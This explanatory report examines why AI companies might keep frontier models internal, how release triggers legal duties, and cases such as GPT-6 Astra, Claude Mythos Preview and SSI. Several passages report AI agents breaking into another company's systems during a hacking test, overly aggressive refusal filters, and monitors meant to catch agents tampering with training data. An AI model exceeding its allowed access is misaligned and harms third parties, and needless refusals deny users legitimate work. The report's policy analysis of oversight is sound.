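# Incentives for AI companies to keep internal systems outside regulation

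## What internal deployment is and why release matters in law

AI companies use their newest models internally before anyone else can. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. It answers questions, writes software and, when working as an "agent", carries out long tasks on its own. The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called frontier developers. Their staff may work for weeks or months with a model the public has never seen, and some models never go on sale.

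Much of the law on AI imposes its main duties when a model leaves the company. A developer that keeps a model in-house may therefore owe regulators less, as well as having a tool its rivals lack. The debate about this is recent. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) surveyed the subject for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* and concluded that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent.

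### Development, internal deployment and release

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it, and most later writers have adopted their definition. Release, or external deployment, means making the system available to anyone outside, whether the general public or a few chosen customers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon therefore counts as released, although in September 2026 Google withheld the model, its most powerful, from the public and gave it only to a restricted group (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

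Development comes before internal deployment and release. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) count a system as deployed once it becomes operational, meaning that it performs tasks and produces value for the company. A model is in development while engineers are still training it and scoring it on test questions, and it is internally deployed once they let it write the company's software.

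Testing is harder to separate from deployment. Developers give outside evaluators access to unreleased models. The evaluators examine the model but don't use it for their own work, so it makes sense to count this as testing and not as release. Such access can start early. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported that OpenAI would no longer limit outside assessment to the period just before launch. Inside the company, deployment and testing overlap. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how staff had limited use of a model built for long tasks and ran into failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

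*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines internal deployment by the work a model does. A model counts if its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", even if customers can use it too. These tasks are AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the company's core systems. The paper rightly criticizes the usual definition for excluding a model from the day it launches, although the model may go on helping to build its successor as before. The paper's definition is probably better for deciding which uses are dangerous. The narrower one suits a question about incentives, which is why a company would use a model but decline to sell it.

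### One model from training to sale

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale in September 2026, is unusually well documented at each stage. While a model is in training, its human handlers are the researchers running and testing it. Other models also had a significant supervising role in Astra's training, which was a first for OpenAI, according to Axios (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

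Trouble began at this stage, before Astra had any customers. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents other than Astra had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. From then on, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra that involved software tools.

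OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's tests and safeguards, describes how staff got access in stages. The model first went through alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends and which could block internal use. OpenAI then deployed it on a restricted basis before making it more widely available inside the company, where Astra models served as coding agents. This was internal deployment in the full sense, because employees were using the model for work while nobody outside the company could buy it.

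OpenAI gave outsiders access to Astra in stages. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the design-software company Canva tried the model on its own internal systems before the launch. For the most advanced security work, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) set out narrower access, first for a small group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. The general rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, followed by paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers who build the model into their own software. Within days, OpenAI was describing customers who used Astra to check financial statements and make better use of their computer chips.

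"Release" therefore covers several events, and a company can stop at any of them. Anthropic stopped short of general sale with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in the spring of 2026. According to the model's system card, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, the first of its kind at the company, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. It opened an early version to widespread staff use on 24 February. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic then supplied it to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

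### How internal versions differ from released ones

A model that the public can use has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, and filters often check its inputs and outputs. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with whatever the user asks, including harmful requests. Researchers want these versions because refusals hide what a model can do. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview when it evaluated the model for catastrophic risks. Because such models are also dangerous, one safeguard listed in the company survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) is to lend them only to staff who apply with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time.

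The second difference is what the system can access. A customer sends requests through an interface that meters and logs them. Kwon and Casper point out that a system inside the company may read the private code base, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Some employees can also rewrite its standing instructions. An internal system with these permissions could alter the training of the next model, which no public chatbot can do.

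In 2025, people could only guess how much of this happened in practice, and Stix and colleagues called their own account speculative. Companies have since confirmed parts of it. OpenAI has written that it considered internal deployments and large training runs its highest-risk workloads because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

Internal use is not always less strictly controlled than public use. Stix and colleagues expected companies to face pressure to weaken safeguards in-house, since safeguards often reduce performance. Astra was partly an exception, because OpenAI built its monitoring of customers on the system it already used to monitor its own use. The internal version pages staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and they are supposed to halt the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within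 30 minutes. OpenAI says the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. All of this is the company's own description, but it suggests that an internal model can refuse less than a released one and still be monitored more closely.

"Internal" use can also include many people who are not employees. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate them. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Some 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These people had been vetted by outside vendors rather than by Anthropic.

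Outsiders seldom learn about a company's internal AI systems unless the company tells them. When a model is released, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces no signals of this kind, so regulators cannot determine on their own which internal systems exist or what they can do. Written disclosure is of limited help because readers without access to the model have little means of checking it, a weakness that Charnock and colleagues concede in their own proposal for more reporting. The main exception so far is a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR was able to examine the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the raw text of the models' step-by-step reasoning, because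 the four companies took part.

### Triggers, and why the law looks to the market

A legal duty starts with an event, which lawyers call a trigger. Owning a car triggers one set of duties, and driving it on a public road triggers others. For most manufactured goods, the important trigger is market entry, when the maker first offers the product to others.

There are sound reasons to regulate products when they are sold. Officials can establish the date of a sale, laboratories can test the finished version, and the product goes to people who did not make it and mostly cannot inspect it. A faulty kettle that never leaves the factory endangers the people who work there, and other laws protect them. AI legislation adopted this approach along with its assumptions. Kwon and Casper identify these as the assumptions that development is clearly separate from deployment and that risk comes from outside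 use.

Frontier models fit those assumptions badly. A developer can retrain an internal model and connect it to new systems continuously, with no numbered version for an inspector to examine. An internal model can also cause harm before any customer uses it, as when agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Lawmakers don't have to wait for a product to reach the market before regulating it. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are regulated even if they sell nothing, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) uses this comparison to argue for oversight of internal models. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and that drug companies must submit trial protocols before they begin testing. In these fields, possessing dangerous material or starting a risky activity is enough to trigger regulation.

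EU rules illustrate how the choice of trigger affects what a company must report. Suppose a company trains a model powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, and has signed the EU's code of practice, a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act. If the company sells access to the model in Europe, it must write a detailed report on that model. If it keeps the same model for its own engineers, then on Kwon and Casper's reading the main document it must produce is a general framework describing how it manages risk. It must report serious incidents in both cases.

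That reading is open to dispute. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the Act applies to internal use as an open question, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that a model kept in-house is outside the Act's scope.

### Internal, secret and unregulated

Keeping a model in-house, keeping it secret and keeping it outside the law are separate acts, though people who worry about internal models often speak as if they were one. Anthropic's "Model 2", for example, was internal, but its existence was public. In August 2026 the company described the unreleased model, which its staff were using heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

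A model can also be regulated without the public knowing that it exists. California requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the public does not see these summaries.

The distinction affects both what counts as evidence and which remedies would work. A company may keep a model in-house because it is short of computing power, fears what customers would do with the model, or wants to deny it to competitors, so the lack of a release does not show that the company wanted to escape a regulator. As for remedies, a duty to disclose the model would end the secrecy, but the company could still keep the model in-house. If the company only had to report in confidence, the model would come under the law without the public being informed.

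There are two explanations for why companies hold models back. One is that a strong model is worth more as a private research tool than as a product. The other is that companies want to sell the model, but wait until it is safe and cheap enough to offer. Whether the law should reach internal use at all depends partly on companies' motives, since a rule that applies only on release does more damage if they have good reasons to delay release.

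## The view that companies gain by keeping their best models in-house

A company can earn from a strong new model by charging customers to use it or by using it to build a better one. Several writers expect research to become so valuable a use that companies will stop offering their best models to anyone outside. Stix and colleagues made this argument in April 2025. Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya, who work on AI policy, made it in AI Frontiers that August, and Kwon and Casper connected it to the gaps they had found in AI law. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), is the newest version and the most specific about what a company gives up by releasing a model.

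They all write from outside the companies and reason from what a company in a race would want. Some steps in that reasoning are much stronger than others.

### Automated researchers and a growing lead

The argument starts from a shortage of researchers. Apollo Research, introducing the work of Stix and colleagues, describes research talent as an AI company's most valuable and scarce resource. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and companies compete to hire them. If a model can do part of their job, hiring no longer determines how fast a company can progress, because the company can run as many copies of the model as it has chips for.

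The two uses also benefit the company in different ways. A subscriber who drafts letters with the model pays a monthly fee, while a researcher who uses it to find a better training method improves the next model and probably the ones after that.

Unreleased models already do expert work at a very high level. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Unlike mathematics, AI research depends on slow and expensive experiments as well as ideas, but the companies are clearly using their models for it too. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described Claude as very active in designing its own successor.

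Kwon and Casper apply the same reasoning to other scarce expertise, such as strategic planning and the study of user behavior. They quote Elon Musk's plan for his company's model, Grok, to read every post on the social network X and watch more than 100 million videos a day to choose what each user sees. X benefits from this whether or not the model is for sale.

Some internal uses would lose their value if the company sold the model. Financial trading is the clearest case. If only one firm can forecast a price, it can profit by trading on the forecast, but if ten firms can make the same forecast, competition between them removes most of the profit. An AI company with a good enough model might therefore earn more by trading on its forecasts than by selling the model to every trading firm.

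Delaney and Acharya give the example of "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google encourages its engineers to use and makes available only inside the company. The example is weaker evidence than it looks because Google trained the assistant on its own proprietary data, so it would have reason to keep the assistant private even if it had no interest in racing other companies.

On this view, a research lead then grows. Kwon and Casper write of compounding advantages for the first company to get a transformative model working internally. Suppose, for example, that two companies each need six months to produce a new generation of models. One has an internal model that makes its research 10% faster, and each new generation raises that speed by another 10%. That company finishes five generations in about 23 months, while its rival is still working on its fourth.

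Stix and colleagues add that the companies see themselves in a "winner takes all" race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. If the companies are right, reaching AGI a few months before their rivals could be worth more than years of subscription revenue. Patel makes a similar claim about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. He thinks companies will earn much more in the long run by building it first than by selling somewhat more of what they have now.

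The size of this prize is probably the argument's most important assumption and the hardest to check. If three companies reach AGI within a few months of each other and then undercut each other's prices, being first might be worth little. The speed-up might also shrink with each generation as the easy improvements run out. Even if a lead compounds, that only explains why a company would use its best model internally. The argument explains a refusal to sell the model only if sales would help rivals or take resources away from research.

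### Rivals and distillation

Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would give its competitors a tool that speeds up its own research. If one company sells a model that is good at AI research, engineers at another can buy access and use it to catch up. The better the model is at research, the more the sale helps the competitor.

Companies could partly avoid this problem if, as Patel suggests, their released models refused to do advanced machine-learning research, so that adversaries could not use them to build successors. A company could then sell the model for accounting or law while its own staff used a version without the restriction. But training code is software too, so a model that writes excellent software for banks will also be of some use to a rival laboratory, unless the restriction is so broad that it annoys ordinary customers.

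Rivals can also learn from a released model through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training their own model to imitate its answers. They don't need the original model's code or its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. They also skip much of the trial and error of working out how to produce such answers. The copy is usually incomplete, but it can be far cheaper than the original. Rivals can't distill a model they have no access to, which gives its developer a reason not to sell access to it.

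Company statements from 2026 show that distillation is contentious, but they are weak evidence that it keeps models off the market. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted an open letter on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. The letter defended distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models, and asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate development techniques with misappropriation. Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed it and had published its own position. One would expect such a split, because a company that sells a leading model has more to lose from distillation than one that is catching up. But a company that dislikes distillation can still decide that sales are worth the risk. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general sale in September 2026, when every serious competitor knew how to distil a model.

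The wish to stop rivals from copying a model explains a delayed release better than a permanent refusal to sell. Rivals can't start distilling a model until they have access to it, so a company that waits four months to release one keeps its lead for roughly four months longer. By then its own staff may have a better model, so the company would lose less if others copied the old one.

Keeping a model in-house doesn't protect it from thieves, either. Delaney and Acharya point out that a foreign government wanting to reach the frontier would have to steal an internal model soon after training, since one stolen after its release would already be months old. This makes unreleased models the most valuable targets. In a related report, *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, they judged the industry's security measures probably insufficient against such attackers. Kwon and Casper list what better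 protection would involve, including development systems cut off from the internet and monitoring for disloyal staff. They note that these measures cost money and slow the company down, which a company in a race wants to avoid. A company that holds a model back to deny it to rivals has to pay for that security or risk losing the advantage anyway.

### Computing power

A company's staff and customers can use the same model at the same time, but a chip that is serving customers can't also run the company's experiments. As models get better at research, the company gives up more potential research with every hour of computing power it sells.

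*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Patel supports this with figures from a leaked letter to investors by the fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimated that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes into training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Patel concludes that such companies are really in the business of recursive self-improvement and that serving users is incidental.

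These are an investor's estimates, not Anthropic's own numbers. If they are about right, they support Patel's description of where the effort goes. There would also be a limit to what a company could gain by giving up its customers. If research and internal use already take 70% of the chips, moving the other 30% across would give that work about 43% more chips. That would help a lot in a close race, but Anthropic would have to give up all its customer revenue, which helps pay for the chips.

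The argument also holds only to the extent that a company can't get more chips at a reasonable price. If it could rent as many as it liked, serving customers would take nothing away from research, and a sale would cost the company no more than the rent.

### What a release costs

Patel argues that releasing a model slows down work on the next one, because preparing a model for the public is "a ton of schlep", meaning tedious effort. The company has to build classifiers to catch dangerous requests, design the user interface, and set up secure versions with the cloud companies that will host the model. Lawyers and communications staff get involved. The model also needs extra training for things that customers want but researchers don't, such as making slides or animated videos.

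A company that releases a model also has to maintain it. Kwon and Casper observe that companies are under pressure to keep versions of external systems stable so that customers' own software keeps working. Companies don't face this pressure with internal systems.

But a company may have to do some of this work even if it never releases the model. Patel argues in his essay that the safety problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. For instance, a monitor that can't catch a user making a bioweapon is unlikely to catch a group of AI agents tampering with training data. If he is right, a careful company has to do much of the safety work either way, and only a careless one would avoid it by keeping the model internal. OpenAI's reuse of its internal monitoring for Astra's customers fits this argument.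 A release would still require extra work on the interface, the cloud contracts and the training on slides.

The legal duties that begin at release give companies another reason to keep a model in-house. In the Californian and New York laws that Kwon and Casper examined, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it gives outsiders access. Apollo Research lists avoiding outside oversight and competitors' scrutiny among the attractions of internal deployment. These overlap, because a public report on what a model can do is also useful to rivals. A company that avoids the report also saves the cost of writing it.

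Kwon and Casper expect companies to arrange their activities to keep their advantages under whatever rules apply. This is a sensible prediction about businesses in general, but Kwon and Casper name no company that has held a model back for legal reasons. Their paper therefore establishes that the incentive exists, but not how strong it is.

The last drawback of releasing models is public anger. Patel thinks AI is a year or two away from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish, though he says there is no sign of this in the data so far. Once it can, each release might threaten the jobs of another group of workers, and companies might fear that the government would step in. Patel thinks a company that only improves its models internally would avoid that reaction.

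Fear of regulators may already have affected what companies sell. In August 2026 Dylan Patel (not Dwarkesh Patel), founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that releases were slowing down for political reasons. According to a summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), he said that companies had added overly aggressive filters to their models to reassure regulators, and that this severely limited the models' usefulness. If so, caution reduces a company's sales as well as taking effort, because customers pay less for a model that keeps refusing their requests. One of his examples, OpenAI's delay in releasing its next model, was soon out of date, because Astra went on sale about two weeks later.

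Internal work probably does not escape public anger for long. Mills points out that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. People who learn that a hidden model has attacked another company may well be angrier than if a publicly available product had done it.

### When release pays

Most of these arguments explain why a company would want to use its best model internally, but not why it would refuse to sell it. A company can do both. Anthropic's engineers can still use Claude when customers subscribe to it. However valuable the model is as a researcher, the company gets that value whether or not it sells the model, so this gives it no reason to withhold the model. The question is when selling the model as well would leave the company better off.

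A simple rule captures this. With everything measured in dollars a month, a company that cares only about profit releases a model if

M > R + G + C

where:

- M is the extra margin: what the company would earn with the new model on sale, minus what it would earn from the model it sells already. Running costs come off both figures, except for computing power, which R covers.
- R is the research value of the computing power that the extra sales would divert. Customers who switch from the old model free the chips that were serving them, so only the net increase counts.
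- G is the rivals' gain, counted as the profit the company expects to lose because competitors can use or distil the model.
- C is the cost of compliance and release work. Any expected cost from a public or political backlash belongs here too.

Suppose that releasing a new model would bring a hypothetical company an extra 400 million dollars a month. Release would also take computing power worth 250 million away from research, cost the company 100 million through rivals' gains, and require 20 million of compliance and release work. These costs total 370 million, so the company releases the model and is 30 million a month better off.

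Suppose the company's AI gets better at research, so that the same chips are worth 290 million in the laboratory. The costs rise to 410 million, and the company holds the model back. If the government and the company's own engineers could eliminate the last 20 million, the costs would fall to 390 million and the company would release the model.

| Illustrative case ($ million a month) | M | R | G | C | Net gain from release | Decision |
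|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 250 | 100 | 20 | +30 | Release |
| Research becomes more valuable | 400 | 290 | 100 | 20 | −10 | Hold back |
| The same, with no compliance or release work | 400 | 290 | 100 | 0 | +10 | Release |
| Research more valuable still, with no compliance or release work | 400 | 310 | 100 | 0 | −10 | Hold back |
| Starting point, but the model is out of date sooner | 400 | 250 | 100 | 60 | −10 | Hold back |
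| Research worth 290, sold to a few customers only | 150 | 58 | 60 | 20 | +12 | Release |

Compliance and release costs change the decision only when it is already close. In this example, the 20 million in costs tips the company towards keeping the model in-house only if the research value is between 280 and 300 million. Below that range the company releases the model despite the costs, and above it the company would keep the model in-house even if release were free.

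Legal duties account for only part of the 20 million a month that release costs, so they affect the decision even less than the total does. When research is worth 290 million, release falls 10 million short of being worthwhile for the company. If legal compliance costs 5 million a month and filters, interfaces and cloud contracts cost the other 15 million, abolishing every legal duty would cover only half the shortfall, and the company would still keep the model in-house.

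This result depends on C staying small relative to the other terms, and faster progress could change that. Companies do much of the work of a release once, before launch. If that work costs 120 million and the model sells for six months before something better replaces it, the cost is 20 million a month. If the model is out of date after two months, the cost rises to 60 million a month, and a company that would have released the model now holds back. This is perhaps the best argument for Patel's claim that the gap between internal and public models will grow, because it holds even if no task in preparing a release gets harder.

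Patel's other argument for this conclusion is that a fixed delay matters more when progress is fast. If models improve twice as quickly, a company that releases each one three months late is holding back twice as much ability. That is true, but he leaves out that M in the rule rises too, because customers would pay more for the upgrade as the internal model gets further ahead of the one on sale. Companies would stop releasing models only if the value of research and the damage from rivals grew faster than what customers would pay. That could happen, especially if AI takes over most AI research, but faster progress alone doesn't guarantee it.

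A company could also offer the model only to the few customers who would pay most for it. In the last row of the table, these customers bring in 150 million a month and use a fifth of the computing power. That fifth would be worth 58 million if used for research. Rivals learn less because the company can vet the customers. The company gains 12 million from this limited release, whereas it would lose money on a full one. Anthropic's supply of Mythos Preview to a small number of partners is a similar arrangement, although the company gave security as its reason.

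A small release doesn't avoid compliance costs, because giving even one customer access counts as release. In the example, the compliance cost C is spread over sales of 150 million instead of 400 million, so it takes a larger share of the margin. If companies move towards serving fewer customers, legal duties could start to affect more of their decisions.

A company can also sell what a model produces without giving customers the model itself. Mills reports that some people think one solution is to keep the strongest models in-house and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. Rivals would then see fewer of the models' raw answers, which would make distillation harder. The wording of a law would determine whether offering such a product counts as releasing the model behind it.

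Nobody outside the companies can put real numbers into the rule, but there is some evidence about whether releasing models or keeping them in-house is currently more profitable. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop public releases and keep future frontier models for internal use only. Stix and colleagues predicted this outcome, but for a different reason. Mills's sources doubt that the models are safe enough to release. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, so they evidently think the companies would make more money by releasing the models than by keeping them.

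### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is an extreme example of a company keeping its models in-house. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the company with Daniel Levy. They founded it in 2024 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an approach they call a "straight shot".

Sutskever has defended the plan partly on grounds of computing power. The Decoder reported his argument that although SSI has fewer chips than the big technology companies, it can use them more efficiently for pure research because none are used to serve customers. He also wants to avoid the "rat race" of product launches. In terms of the rule, SSI has decided that R is worth more than anything it could sell.

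The plan was officially unchanged in the summer of 2026. On 27 July NVIDIA (2026), the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it was investing in SSI and supplying new hardware that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. The announcement still described SSI as having one goal and one product. SSI had released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), although it had raised more than $7 billion and had a valuation of $32 billion. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

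Sutskever had already softened the plan by then. Marketing AI Institute quotes him as saying in a podcast interview that "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan", even a straight shot. According to The Decoder, he conceded that SSI might need to release its AI gradually to show society how powerful it is. This reason for release has nothing to do with profit, so the rule leaves it out.

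SSI is evidence that investors will support a laboratory without customers for at least two years. It is much weaker evidence on whether a company should hold back a model that people want to buy. SSI has no older product on the market, so all of its sales would count as extra margin, and a good model would give it a strong reason to release. But outsiders don't know whether SSI has such a model. If it doesn't, M is close to zero and the company gives up very little by waiting.

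Keeping its work in-house also hasn't freed SSI from having to persuade outsiders. It has no customers to pay for its chips, so it had to show its closely guarded research to NVIDIA, which makes them. NVIDIA invested after getting what it called "rare access" to that research.

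## The view that sales and safety decide what companies release

Unlike SSI, Anthropic and OpenAI have customers to lose. Executives at both companies explain their decisions more simply than their critics do, saying that a company sells its models because it needs the money and holds one back when it is too dangerous to sell. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had set out to show that a company could "build carefully and succeed commercially", though he admitted that commercial incentives can also start a race to the bottom.

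If this account is right, an unreleased model is usually waiting for safeguards, and laws that apply on release will reach most models eventually.

### Paying for computing power

Anthropic's finances became public in October 2026, when it filed a Form S-1, the document a company must give American regulators before selling shares to the public. Tully (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025. Computing power is the company's largest expense, but it has been falling as a share of revenue. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it was spending 48 cents, and it made an operating profit of $974 million.

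Customers therefore now pay for the research. Anthropic's computing bill for the half-year was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development, and the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. This split is close to the leaked investor estimate that led Dwarkesh Patel to conclude that serving users is incidental to such companies.

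The revenue figures, however, suggest that research has to be extremely valuable before a company would give up its customers for it. Computing power that cost less than $3 billion earned $16.3 billion, or more than five dollars for each dollar spent, before salaries and other costs. These figures are averages over every model on sale, so they don't show what the newest model adds, which the release rule in the previous section depends on.

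Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it has. Tully counted seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, and Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

How long could Anthropic last without selling anything? It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its stock listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together that is $213 billion, enough for about five years of computing at the third-quarter rate of $40 billion a year. If spending keeps growing fourfold a year, however, the total spent after t years is

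40 × (4^t − 1) / ln 4 billion dollars,

which reaches 213 after about a year and a half. A company that wanted to stay in the race could not live on its savings for long.

OpenAI relies on investors more heavily. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), which cited the Financial Times. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put its expected cash burn at $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Investors have so far covered the difference, so a company can keep training models without breaking even, as long as people believe that it will sell a great deal later.

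The need for sales does not necessarily require a company to sell its strongest model. It can earn a lot from its second-best model if customers still prefer it to what rivals offer. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, although its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was not on general sale in those months.

### Rivals, investors and users

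Customers don't stay loyal to a model that falls behind. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers and warned that the lead "could be fleeting". Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, but growth slowed to 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blamed the slowdown mainly on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. He wrote that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

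Astra can explain only a little of the slowdown, because it went on sale on 3 September and the quarter ended four weeks later. Growth rates also tend to fall as a company gets bigger. But Mowshowitz's general point is plausible, especially given how Anthropic charges. Usage-based fees brought in about 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year, according to The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, an article written with AI assistance. Customers who pay by use can often move work to a rival's model as soon as a better one appears.

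Competition of this kind forces a company to sell a model about as good as its rivals' best, so a company that is far ahead doesn't have to sell its own best. If Anthropic's second-best model were better than everything else on the market, customers would have no better alternative, and Anthropic could keep its best model for itself. The commercial argument for release is therefore weakest for the company with the longest lead, whose internal model regulators would most want to know about.

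Investors may not push for sales, though they are usually assumed to. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, against an offer price of $83, and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. That is about 30 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. People who pay that much are betting on a business that mostly doesn't exist yet. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An investor who believes this could reasonably prefer faster research to better quarterly results.

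Anthropic's shareholders couldn't force the company to release a system. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects against its shareholders' returns. A company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic generally chooses most of the board. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

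The last commercial reason for release is that companies learn from users. Millions of people will try things that a company's staff would not think of, and Patel argues that public use would help companies improve alignment. But when OpenAI's staff made limited use of a model built for long tasks, they found failures that the company's tests had missed, so a company can learn a good deal without a release. A company that mainly wants a better AI researcher also has little to learn from customers who use its models to make slides. The chance to learn from users probably affects how a company releases a model more than whether it releases one.

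### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The best-known model held back for safety is Claude Mythos Preview.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations, citing a leap in its ability to hack. The organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for a stock listing. The next day it extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. According to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), the expansion came with a warning that within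 6 to 12 months many other companies might have models of this class and might release them without similar safeguards.

On 9 June, after a restriction of about two months, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door", and that journalists had fallen for the drama. He compared the episode to 2019, when OpenAI presented its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic worked on that announcement.

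The danger was at least partly real, though. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, although the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The details also fit Anthropic's explanation fairly well, since the company named hacking as the danger and gave the model first to defenders who could use the time to repair their systems.

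Marcus is right that the restraint was brief, and it seems to have cost Anthropic little, since its revenue more than doubled during the same quarter. The draft listing papers came eight days before the launch, and a company preparing to seek investors has an obvious reason to want its best product on the market. The dates alone don't prove that the listing influenced the launch, because the safeguards may have been ready by then.

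OpenAI followed a similar sequence with Astra. It began selling the model 27 days after finding that it might reach OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability. Both companies sold their models despite the danger, though it affected the date and terms of sale.

### Models that staff think are too unsafe to release

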